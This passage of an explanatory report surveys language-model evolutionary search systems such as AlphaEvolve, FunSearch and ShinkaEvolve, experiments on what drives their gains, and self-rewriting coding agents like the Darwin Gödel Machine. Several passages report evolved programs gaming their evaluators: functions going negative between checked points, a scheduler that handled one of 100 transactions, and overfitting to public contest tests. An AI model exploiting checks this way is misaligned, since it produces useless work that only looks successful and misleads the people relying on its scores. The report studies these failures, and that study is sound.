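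In each round, the software draws one program from the database as the parent and a few others as inspiration, and builds a prompt from them. In the illustration, the prompt includes the parent, which labelled 86.2% of images correctly, an earlier program that labelled 79.6% correctly, and a request for a new idea. The language model replies with an edit, which specifies a passage to find in the parent and a passage to replace it. Here the edit introduces a larger network and a different optimiser, the routine that adjusts the small network's weights. The software makes the replacement, the evaluator runs and scores the new program, and the software stores the program and its score in the database. Any later prompt may include it.

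The database is S in the earlier notation, and it affects the generator G(x | S) only through the prompt. Besides the scores, the prompt can contain whatever a program printed when it ran, so the model may have more information than the totals that drive natural selection provide. Because evaluating one program can take 100 hours of computing, users can arrange the tests in stages so that weak programs never reach the tests that need the most computing.

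The language model's weights, the evaluator, the code outside the marked blocks and the rules for sampling programs all stay fixed throughout, while the collection of programs and scores changes. Users can also let the model suggest instructions for its own prompts, which then evolve in a second database. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick suggestions and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*, each experiment now stores its choice of models when the user creates it, and later changes to the default do not affect it. Any improvement in the programs during an experiment is therefore not due to a newer model.

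### How the database keeps variety

If the software always edited the highest-scoring program, every program would soon descend from one ancestor, and the search would stall once no single edit improved that design. A biological population likewise stops adapting when selection has used up its variation. To avoid this, AlphaEvolve's database draws on two methods from evolutionary computing, niches and islands.

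The niches come from MAP-Elites, which sorts programs by features other than their score and keeps the best program in each group. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples. A short, simple program then competes only with other short, simple programs, so it can survive even if a longer one scores higher. Islands are separate populations that evolve in parallel and occasionally exchange programs, so an unusual design has time to improve before it competes with the best program overall.

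Novikov and colleagues do not give AlphaEvolve's exact rules, but the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* contains pseudocode for its 2023 predecessor, FunSearch. FunSearch keeps ten islands. Every four hours it wipes the five whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. Within an island, programs with identical test results form a cluster, and the chance of drawing from cluster i is proportional to exp(sᵢ/T), where sᵢ is the cluster's score and T is a parameter called the temperature.

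The temperature falls steadily from 0.1 towards zero as the island receives 30,000 programs, then jumps back to 0.1. If one cluster scores 0.1 higher than another, the software is 2.7 times as likely to pick it when the temperature is 0.1, and 148 times as likely when the temperature is 0.02. The search therefore alternates between trying many designs and concentrating on the best ones. The prompt shows the model two programs, the weaker one first, with version numbers at the end of their names. The model then writes the next version.

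### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

FunSearch paired a trained language model from Google's PaLM 2 family with an evaluator. *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023) reported new results on the cap set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a high-dimensional grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions, the system found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. Each run built on its own earlier programs, but the runs were separate, so the result came from both improving earlier programs and choosing the best of many independent samples.

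Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function of up to 10–20 lines | A whole file of up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate a program | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
| Samples from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
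| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Benefits from the best available |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background and feedback |
| Scores | One | Several at once |

The drop from millions of samples to thousands fits the earlier calculation, in which a better-informed generator needed far fewer tries. But stronger models, fuller prompts and longer evaluations all came at the same time, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each one helped.

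### The results of May 2025

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics, starting each time from a simple or random construction. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched constructions may already be the best possible. Some improvements are tiny. For example, a bound in a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős went from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one, where the previous record was 592.

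AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The school method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7² = 49. Some earlier methods also used fewer than 49, but they cannot be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. Applying AlphaEvolve's method repeatedly lowers the number of multiplications for n × n matrices from roughly n^2.807 to n^2.792.

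AlphaEvolve found the 48-step method indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The first program was a standard search by gradient descent. The evaluator recorded the smallest number of multiplications each program reached and how many of its random starts reached that number. The second figure gave credit for partial progress, because a program could score higher by reaching the same number more reliably. In one case that Novikov and colleagues show in detail, 15 successive mutations changed the program's optimiser, starting values and measure of error.

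Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. One problem was to decide which machine should run a new job. If a job uses up a machine's memory while half its processors are idle, no other job can use those processors. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m the share of its free memory. The evolved rule gives each machine the score

−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

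and prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms add up to at least 2, and to exactly 2 when c = m, so the rule favours machines on which the job would use both resources in equal proportion. A machine with c = m = 20% scores −2.4, while one with c = 10% and m = 40% scores −4.75. Google tested the rule on recent workloads that had played no part in its selection and then introduced it in all its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity.

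AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made them 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This speeds up the training of future Gemini models but does not alter the weights of the ones AlphaEvolve was using. Novikov and colleagues call such gains moderate and estimate that they take months to feed back into the system. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports further uses, including a 20% cut in unnecessary writing to storage in Google's Spanner database and 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants.

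### Removing one component at a time

To find out where the gains came from, Novikov and colleagues disabled one component of AlphaEvolve at a time and gave each reduced version the same computing budget. They tested these versions on finding faster ways to multiply matrices and on fitting as many spheres as possible around a central one.

| Version | What they changed | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No evolution | The model always received the initial program | Both |
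| No context | The prompt had no added information about the problem | Both |
| No evolving instructions | The model no longer suggested instructions for its own prompts | Matrices |
| No whole-file changes | Only the measure of error could change | Matrices |
| Small model only | One small model replaced the mixture | Matrices |

The full system did better than every reduced version, and Novikov and colleagues describe each component's contribution as significant. They show the sizes of these effects only as curves on a graph, averaged over several targets and three runs. The version without evolution is what this report calls independent sampling, because nothing the model wrote reached a later prompt. It had the same weights, evaluator and budget as the full system but did worse on both tasks, so AlphaEvolve's performance depends on its record. But the developers ran these tests themselves,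 and on only two tasks.

The FunSearch supplement reports success counts for a similar experiment. The task was to build an admissible set of 3,003 vectors, which mathematicians can use to construct large cap sets. FunSearch reached this target in 2 of 5 runs, each of about 2.5 million programs. It never reached it in five runs without evolution, in five with a single island, or in five without the fixed outer program that normally surrounds the evolving function. With one earlier program in the prompt instead of two, it succeeded once. Two successes with evolution and none without is weak evidence by itself, because both successes would fall among the full system's five runs 22% of the time even if evolution made no difference. The full system also had the highest average size for the largest set found, which makes it somewhat safer to conclude that evolution helped.

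The FunSearch team also kept the database and replaced the language model with random changes to the code, such as inserting an operation or swapping one for another. Even after more than 50 million programs, every run was still at least 240 vectors short. This version resembles natural selection because it keeps a record and selects from it, while the changes themselves are random. It did better than the team had expected, although they had tuned the types of changes by hand, using FunSearch's best programs as a guide. On this task, removing either the record or the language model gave worse results than the complete system.

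### Programs for a whole range of cases

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The team, which included the mathematician Terence Tao, usually took no more than a few hours to set up a problem. AlphaEvolve matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several, but it failed to match some others.

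For most problems, the researchers ran AlphaEvolve in what they call search mode. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve the best object found so far, and is scored on the quality of the object it ends with. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of candidates. The record contains the best object as well as the programs, and several programs, each improving on the last one's result, often produce the final object. Early programs make large gains from a random start, and later ones make fine adjustments that might achieve little without that earlier work.

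In generalizer mode, by contrast, a program has to solve the problem for any size n, and the evaluator scores it across a range of sizes. One of these problems uses arithmetic modulo a prime number p, where a three-dimensional space has only p³ points. A Kakeya set contains a line in every possible direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. AlphaEvolve's score was the average size over many large primes, adjusted for the size of the space. It found a construction with at most

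p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The first two terms match the best earlier construction, so the improvement is small. Deep Think, another Google DeepMind system, derived the formula with a proof, and the company's AlphaProof turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. The construction therefore works for infinitely many primes that the evaluator never tried.

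Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve produced more general programs when it was shown its best solutions only for small n than when it had more data. Results also improved when one experiment covered several related versions of a problem, such as different numbers of points in different dimensions. They think a method that works well for one version is likely to be a good starting point for the others.

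The form of the score mattered too. One problem asks for cylinders that all touch one another. Counting how many touch would give no credit for bringing two of them closer together, so the team used a score based on distances, which led to faster and better results. AlphaEvolve also exploited gaps in evaluators. For example, if a function must be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only some points, a program can score highly with a function that is negative between those points.

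The language model's ability mattered more on harder problems. On a fairly easy one, a cheap model needed only about twice as many calls as a strong one, at about a fifteenth of the price for input text and a thirtieth for output, and it could beat the published record for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of strong and cheap models sometimes did better than strong models alone, perhaps because the weaker ones added variety.

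Georgiev and colleagues conclude that AlphaEvolve is best at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to find, and is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight. By late 2026 AI models were also proving major theorems by other means, so AlphaEvolve no longer represents the most advanced AI mathematics. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists ten results from an internal OpenAI model, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture.

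### Whether anything carries over to the next problem

AlphaEvolve easily passes the test for retention. Users can pause an experiment and resume it later with its database, and a finished program works outside the system. Google's scheduling rule, for example, assigns jobs without calling a language model. The idea may have come partly from Gemini's weights, but the improvement is in a few lines of code. If Google deleted those lines, the scheduler would lose the improvement even though Gemini had not changed.

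AlphaEvolve also passes the test for accumulation within a single problem. The matrix program needed 15 mutations, each applied to the result of earlier ones, and the version without evolution could not build on its own edits. The chains of programs in search mode provide similar evidence.

Transfer depends on how different the new task is. The scheduling rule worked on new workloads, and Google used half of the matrix shapes it collected for the Gemini work only to test whether the result applied more widely. In bin packing, which means fitting items into as few bins as possible, FunSearch selected programs on problems with 5,000 items, and the developers then tested them on problems with 10,000. Over ten runs, the programs used on average 0.44% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 3.90% for the better of two standard rules. Each example involves new cases of the same problem,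 like the unseen combinations of proteins in Valiant's theory.

There is no such evidence for different problems, and the usual set-up is unlikely to produce any. FunSearch creates a new database for each run and puts the user's starting program on every island. In Google Cloud's version of AlphaEvolve, every stored program belongs to a single experiment. Google Cloud does not state outright that a new experiment makes no use of earlier ones, but the user has to supply the starting program again. However many problems the user has already solved, the next one therefore begins with the same generator and a database that contains only one seed program or a few simple ones.

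A user could manually reuse an old program on a new problem by pasting it into the prompt or using it as the seed. To test for transfer, researchers could start half of a set of new problems with a database from a related problem and the other half with the usual seed, then compare the results. The gains from combining related versions in one experiment suggest that this might help, but the evaluator scored all the versions in that experiment, so none was truly new. Novikov and colleagues propose training future Gemini models on what AlphaEvolve finds, but that would change the weights.

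For now, AlphaEvolve's users hold most of the knowledge that carries over from one problem to the next. Georgiev and colleagues write that they became better at prompting AlphaEvolve with practice, and that experts in a problem always got much better results than other users. In one experiment they asked for a small Nikodym set, a relative of the Kakeya set, in a plane of q² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets only about q log q points smaller than the whole plane. When they told it that a saving of about q^(3/2) points was possible, which is far more for large q, it came close immediately and eventually reached it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months adjusting their goals and scores before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions.

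## Experiments that test how much evolutionary search adds

Google DeepMind tested AlphaEvolve's components itself, and on only two tasks. In 2026 other researchers ran larger comparisons of similar systems, and some found that simple sampling did about as well as evolutionary search. It is tempting to conclude that such systems do not learn, but that conclusion runs three questions together:

- Does the system improve at all?
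- Does the record cause the improvement? In other words, does showing the model earlier attempts lead to better new ones?
- Does selection by score cause it? In other words, does it help to pick those earlier attempts by how well they did?

Researchers can test whether a system improves by comparing its final program with the one it started from. To test whether the record matters, they have to compare the system with independent sampling on the same budget. A record might help even if selection by score adds nothing, so testing selection requires comparing two systems that both show the model earlier attempts, where only one picks those attempts by score.

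### How ShinkaEvolve chooses what the model sees

AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so most outside researchers use open substitutes. One is ShinkaEvolve, which Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) of Sakana AI describe as a way to get similar results from far fewer programs. Like AlphaEvolve, it keeps programs on several islands and uses language models to edit a parent program, rewrite it or combine it with another.

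One of its rules for choosing the parent weighs a program's score against how often the system has already used it. The chance of picking program i is proportional to

wᵢ = σ(λ(Fᵢ − F₀)) × 1/(1 + Nᵢ),

where Fᵢ is the program's score, F₀ is the median score, λ sets how much scores matter and Nᵢ is the number of offspring the program already has. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a strong program has σ = 0.9 and eight offspring, so its weight is 0.9/9 = 0.1. A program with the median score and no offspring has a weight of 0.5, so the software is five times as likely to pick it.

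ShinkaEvolve also filters out near-copies of programs it already has, and it learns which of several language models produces the most improvement. Every few generations a model writes notes on what has worked, and the software adds them to later prompts. After trying 150 programs, the system found a slightly better way than AlphaEvolve's to pack 26 circles into a square.

Lange and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the parent. Always using the initial program, without feedback, did worst. When the parent was always the best program so far, scores rose quickly and then stalled. The weighted rule did best. But the worst method lacked both the record and selection by score, so its poor result could be due to either. Picking parents at random from everything the system had tried would better separate the two. ShinkaEvolve can pick parents at random, but only from an archive that has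 a fixed size and favours high-scoring programs, so that setting alone would not remove selection.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Their paper did not come from a competitor of ShinkaEvolve, since Risi works at Sakana AI, which developed it, and Gideoni did part of the work there as an intern. They also tuned some of ShinkaEvolve's settings, because otherwise it was not competitive with their baselines.

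Their first baseline is independent sampling. The second, which they call sequential conditioned sampling, generates programs in batches of 20. From the second batch on, the software adds to each prompt three programs, chosen at random from those that ran successfully in the previous batch, and their scores. After ten batches, the software starts over with no earlier programs in the prompt.

Sequential conditioned sampling therefore keeps a record, but the software selects by score only when it picks the final answer. Scores can still have some effect before then, because the model receives them and may imitate the best of the three programs. The software also discards programs that crash, which is a crude kind of selection.

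The team took nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. In each, a program outputs a list of numbers, such as the positions of circles, and a checker scores the list. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts, which contained little expert advice, and each spent $20 per problem. The table gives their best results, with AlphaEvolve's published results for reference.

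| Problem | Better | Independent sampling | Sequential conditioned sampling | ShinkaEvolve | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.522 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8955 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3810 | 0.3809 |
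| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1095 | 1.1584 |
| Largest over smallest distance, 16 points | Lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Smallest triangle among 11 points | Higher | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | Higher | 438 | 438 | 402 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63598 | 2.63586 |

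Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential conditioned sampling did so on six. The baselines were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs at once.

The same table offers a rough test of whether the record and selection helped. Adding a record to independent sampling led to a better result on four problems, a worse one on two and a tie on three. ShinkaEvolve, which adds selection by score and much else, beat sequential conditioned sampling on three problems, lost on four and tied on two. These results are weak evidence that the record helped and no evidence that selection by score did. With only nine problems, chance could easily produce either pattern.

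The record looked more useful in 10 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle, where each method had 24 hours to train a model on a given dataset. Independent sampling did at least as well as AIDE, an evolutionary system built for such competitions, in 2 of them, and sequential conditioned sampling did so in 6. Sequential conditioned sampling beat independent sampling in 7. First attempts at these tasks almost always crashed, so the team let both baselines repair each program until it ran, which gave even the independent samples a short record of their own errors.

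Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming-contest problems when each method could write 50 programs. Gideoni and colleagues, who were surprised by how clear the result was, suggest that ShinkaEvolve may waste samples on small edits when a complete rewrite would do better, or that its strictly sequential search may lead it to pursue a poor approach. If the second explanation is right, a record can do harm as well as good, because the model keeps working on whatever it sees.

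### What mattered more than the search method

For the uncertainty inequality, all the methods reached 0.3521, which suggested that the problem's set-up limited the result. The task is to build a function out of standard pieces, and the original set-up allowed four. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight and rescaled them to avoid rounding errors. Every method then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. AlphaEvolve had lowered the earlier record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, so the new set-up improved the result by roughly 20 times as much.

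A person made this change, which altered the selector (h in the first section's notation) and the range of possible candidates. A generate-and-select system normally keeps both fixed. The system improved within the space people had given it, but it could not learn that the space was too small.

Advice in the prompt also made a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles includes hints such as placing circles in the corners. ShinkaEvolve found its best known result in three out of three runs with those hints, and in one out of three with a plain prompt. The same hints made both baselines slightly worse, probably because the hints address mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tends to make. Researchers who compare two systems with different prompts may therefore credit the search method with gains that came from the prompt.

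Selection by score can also fail because the score is noisy. The team had several methods design an agent for competition mathematics, meaning a fixed sequence of up to ten calls to a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. The usual procedure scores each design by running it three times on 30 questions. Designs that automated search chose this way lost more than 10% in accuracy on the next year's questions. Simple majority votes, in which the model answers several times and the most common answer wins, lost about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but that cannot explain why the designs chosen by search lost more.

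Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the score to half a percentage point would take more than 60 runs through the questions. With three runs, the standard deviation would be at least 2.2 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good designs would appear about five points better than it is. When the team scored the chosen designs ten times, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the one from independent sampling. When they retested the most promising designs before choosing one, they got a better design, which did about as well as a majority vote over ten answers.

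A noisy selector affects the record as well as the final choice. If the system keeps building on designs that scored well by luck, the measured score can rise for many rounds without the designs improving.

### One run and a small budget

Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) show in *Evolution or Illusion?* how misleading one run can be. They ran three other evolutionary systems 40 times each on five tasks, for 200 rounds per run. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud providers, a system called EvoX ranked last by average result but first by the best of its 40 runs.

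Their data also bear on how much the record adds. For a fixed number of proposals, a few long runs make more use of the record than many short runs, which share nothing and so are closer to independent sampling. On a task about scheduling work for language models, with about 800 proposals in total, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 rounds, while OpenEvolve, an open imitation of AlphaEvolve, did best with 36 runs of 22 rounds. So the value of a longer record depended on the system as well as the task.

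Extra runs also revealed a flaw in one evaluator. On a task where programs had to schedule 100 transactions, Oved and colleagues found a program that scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. It scheduled only one transaction. The evaluator did not check for the other 99, so selection by score worked as designed but chose a useless program.

The small budget is another limit. In the 11-dimensional sphere problem, AlphaEvolve placed 593 spheres, while both baselines placed 438 and ShinkaEvolve placed 402. The gap shows that $20 was not enough to reach the level of the published discoveries. It doesn't show that AlphaEvolve's search method is better, because AlphaEvolve probably spent far more than $20 and had more expert advice. A record may also matter more in a longer search, though Gideoni and colleagues think their results probably hold for larger budgets. They point to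 a project on formal proofs that spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple evolutionary system competitive with AlphaEvolve. That system still evolved its candidates, so it is better evidence against the need for complicated machinery than against the need for a record.

### Tests that reset the record

*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Zhan Shi, 2026) isolates the effect of the record more directly, in 1,750 runs. Its system improves a prompt or a short Python function. In each round, a language model sees the current version and some of that version's failures, then writes a new one. The experiment compares two conditions with the same number of evaluations. In one condition, the model is always shown the starting version, so it never sees anything it wrote earlier. In the other, it is shown the best version so far.

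Across seven tasks and four ways of reporting failures, building on the best version raised average accuracy by 0.238 on examples not used in the search. When the model saw four failures per round, accuracy rose from 0.633 to 0.946. The model that started afresh instead reached only 0.789, even when given a summary of all the failures with the correct answers. Using a larger model to write the new versions did not help on the three tasks where it was tried.

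A task with customer messages to a bank shows why. The prompt has to sort messages into 12 categories, but the exact category names appear only in the feedback on failures. Yang and Zhan Shi told the model to copy such facts into the prompt. The version that always started afresh saw the same four failures each time, so its final prompt always contained four names, and its accuracy was 0.317. In the version that kept its earlier work, messages no longer failed once the prompt contained their category names, so other messages appeared in the feedback. Its final prompt contained 11.7 names on average, and its accuracy was 0.856.

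This passes the tests for accumulation and for dependence on the record, with a model whose weights never changed. However, Yang and Zhan Shi built five of the seven tasks so that the model had to discover rules from feedback, which they note favours accumulation. On two tasks that the model could mostly do already, keeping the record made almost no difference. They also chose the version to build on by its score, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the record from the effect of selection. Comparing this system with one that always edited its latest version, whatever the score, would show how much selection adds.

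*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among services. Each method made 64 proposals in each of ten runs. Evolution began with 16 programs, then made four changes in each of 12 rounds. Its best score kept rising, while repeated prompting without evolution gained little after the first few proposals.

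Li (2026) found the opposite in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, where the task was to discover a formula that fits some data. Every method had 100 calls to the same model on each of 75 runs. Showing the model formulas selected from earlier attempts gave a median error of 0.045, compared with 0.049 for independent sampling, and both methods solved 16 of the 75 runs. Asking the model to combine the best parts of several formulas raised the error to 0.200. The quality of a run's first proposals predicted almost perfectly whether it would succeed.

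Li then kept the independent samples but combined their terms. A formula such as 3x² + 2 sin x is a sum of terms, so the software can split 100 formulas into a shared list of terms and add some standard ones. It then searches the list for the set of up to six terms that best fits the data. This solved 50 of the 75 runs. Using the terms of just one formula brought the error back to about the level of independent sampling, so the gain came from pooling many attempts. The selection method also mattered. In a larger test of 717 runs with identical lists, methods that scored whole sets of terms solved 165 to 169 runs, while methods that ranked each term separately solved 74 to 78.

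So Li's system depends on a record and on selection by score, even though the model receives neither. Its gains did not accumulate when Li repeated the process for four more generations. The number of solved runs fell from 50 to 47, then rose to 51 and stayed there.

The two sets of experiments probably have conflicting results because their selectors differ in how well they can reward partial progress. Each category name added to the bank prompt raises its accuracy, whatever the other names are. But a correct term in a formula may not reduce the error until the other terms are there too. If so, the selector cannot reward partial progress, as in the all-or-nothing version of the three-step example.

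### What happens inside a run

A system's final score doesn't show how the system reached it. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected full logs of 121 runs, each 100 rounds long, in a dataset called EvoTrace. The runs cover four systems (OpenEvolve, EvoX, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA), five language models and 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests. The team also built EvoReplay, which can return to any point in a run and try something different from there.

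In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added had been deleted earlier in the same chain of descent. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, a number that controls how quickly a search settles down changed from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back a few rounds later, and the same line then disappeared and returned again. Not all of the 30% is repeated work because, according to an appendix, it also includes lines that differ from a deleted line only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing.

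Patel had a similar complaint about Claude Code's summaries. A database of programs and scores contains the versions that worked but often omits the reasons for dropping a line, so the model may well propose that line again. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model what earlier versions deleted, which would change the record but not the weights.

The best programs were a median of only six edits from the starting program in mathematics and four in the contests, so most of the 100 rounds went into edits that did not lead to the best program. This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the cumulative search in the three-step example also discards nearly all its tries. But a short chain of edits limits how much a run can have built up, and AlphaEvolve's chain of 15 successive changes to its matrix program looks unusually long by comparison.

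To test whether breakthroughs were luck, the team took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original, but their median score was 0.76 of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the prompt's content makes the gain broadly repeatable. That conclusion is too strong, because the 0.76 figure compares total scores rather than gains. If the parent program already had 0.9 of the new score, a program at 0.76 is worse than its parent. In one of their examples, the replays reached 0.96 by roughly reverting to the parent's approach. The team also didn't try the same task with an empty record, so the experiment can't show how much the earlier programs contributed.

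On the mathematics problems, much of the progress late in the runs came from adjusting numbers. The team took programs from the middle of a run and tuned a few constants in each with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide which values to try next. Each program got only 24 tries. The tuned program was at least as good as the best program of the whole run in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one of them, evolution had reached 0.521 in 100 rounds, and tuning an intermediate program raised the score to 0.886.

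This result is a good reason to doubt that the later rounds found new ideas, or that a language model is the right tool for choosing constants. A system with a record could still improve, because Bayesian optimisation also works by generating and selecting, with a generator that uses much less compute. It also started from a program that had already evolved for part of the run.

On contest problems, the systems selected programs by their score on public tests, and Pelleriti and colleagues then scored the results on the contest's private tests. Nine of 30 results had improved on the public tests but become worse on the private ones. Some of the nine lost only a point or two of contest rating, but three lost more than 400. Pelleriti and colleagues write that two of the four systems overfitted in this way on at least 30% of their problems, but by their own counts three did: EvoX (3 of 8), OpenEvolve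 (3 of 9) and ShinkaEvolve (2 of 6). Selection by score did affect what the systems kept here, but some of what they kept was useful only on the tests used to select it.

### A team of agents at equal cost

Developers often divide an agent into several roles, each with its own prompt, and report that the team does better than one agent, but the team also makes more calls to the model. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (September 2026), Dylan, Brennan and colleagues gave a team and a single agent about 2,500 calls each to improve their prompts. Every role used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with frozen weights.

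The main test was ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating an object and putting it away. On 134 tasks that the search had not used, the single agent solved 88 before its prompt evolved and 101 afterwards, a gain that chance would rarely produce (p = 0.02). A team with a planner, an executor and a critic solved 103, but chance could easily explain the two extra tasks (p = 0.80), and the team needed 1.8 times as many calls per task.

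The planner and critic contributed little because evolution never found useful prompts for them. Their prompts stayed empty, and the planner's advice changed the executor's action only 14% of the time. In an online-shopping test, evolving the single agent's prompt barely changed its score, from 0.242 to 0.245, and the team scored 0.185. Dylan and colleagues say that a larger model, or a different model in each role, might let a planner or critic contribute more.

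This result compares ways to arrange an agent, not a system that has a record with one that has none, because both the single agent and the team of agents used prompts selected by score. The single agent before and after the search is the relevant comparison for whether a frozen model can improve as part of a system. It solved 13 more tasks after gaining about 420 characters of instructions, such as opening a closed container before taking something out of it. Deleting those instructions restores the original agent, which solved 88. But the search produced only eight new prompts, and the researchers didn't test whether the best of eight independent attempts would have done as well.

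## Coding agents that rewrite their own code

In the systems described so far, the search improved programs or prompts, but the software that ran the search stayed the same. Several research groups have let the search change part of that software too. They start with a coding agent, which is a language model inside a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it read files, run commands and edit code. Because the scaffold is ordinary code, the agent can edit it, and the edited agent can then make the next edit. Such a system might get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks, with no change to the model's weights.

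The idea is much older than language models. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it through programs such as EURISKO, a 1980s system that stored its problem-solving rules as data it could modify and test. EURISKO depended on its user to judge the results and prune the bad rules, so a person did much of the selecting.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that would need no such person, because it would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. The machine contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own starting code, what it knows about its environment, and its utility, which is usually the total reward it can expect:

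u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the end of the machine's life. The proof searcher looks for a program that would rewrite the machine's code, together with a proof that running this program now gives a higher u than leaving the code alone. When it finds such a pair, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

A system that leaves its code alone can keep searching for a better rewrite. A proof that a rewrite beats leaving the code alone therefore also shows that making the rewrite now is better than waiting for another one. For this reason Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the available resources.

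But the machine cannot make an improvement unless it can prove that the change will help. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that it will never be able to prove some true statements, but the practical obstacle is more serious. Nobody knows how to prove that a language model will fix more bugs if it gets a new search tool, because the answer depends on how developers trained the model and on the bugs.

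### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent built around Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent has one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them entirely.

In each round, the software first chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance of being chosen, however low its score. The rule is almost the same as ShinkaEvolve's, except that the software compares each score with a fixed 50% instead of the median, and counts only children that can still edit code.

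A separate frozen model, OpenAI's o1, then receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It proposes one general improvement, written as a request to a programmer. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code, and the modified copy is the child. Showing o1 the hidden tests could have led it to put answers into the agents, but the team inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

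Finally, the child attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt another 140. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even one that scores below its parent. In the main run, it kept 41 of the 80 children.

In AlphaEvolve, the record affects the generator only through the prompt. Here the generator consists of the frozen weights θ and the agent's code c, which comes from the record. The next agent comes from a distribution G(c′ | θ, c, F), where F is the report on the parent's failure. After an update, the same weights run inside a different program. The system cannot change the weights, the instructions for o1, the benchmark, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping children.

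### What 80 rounds achieved

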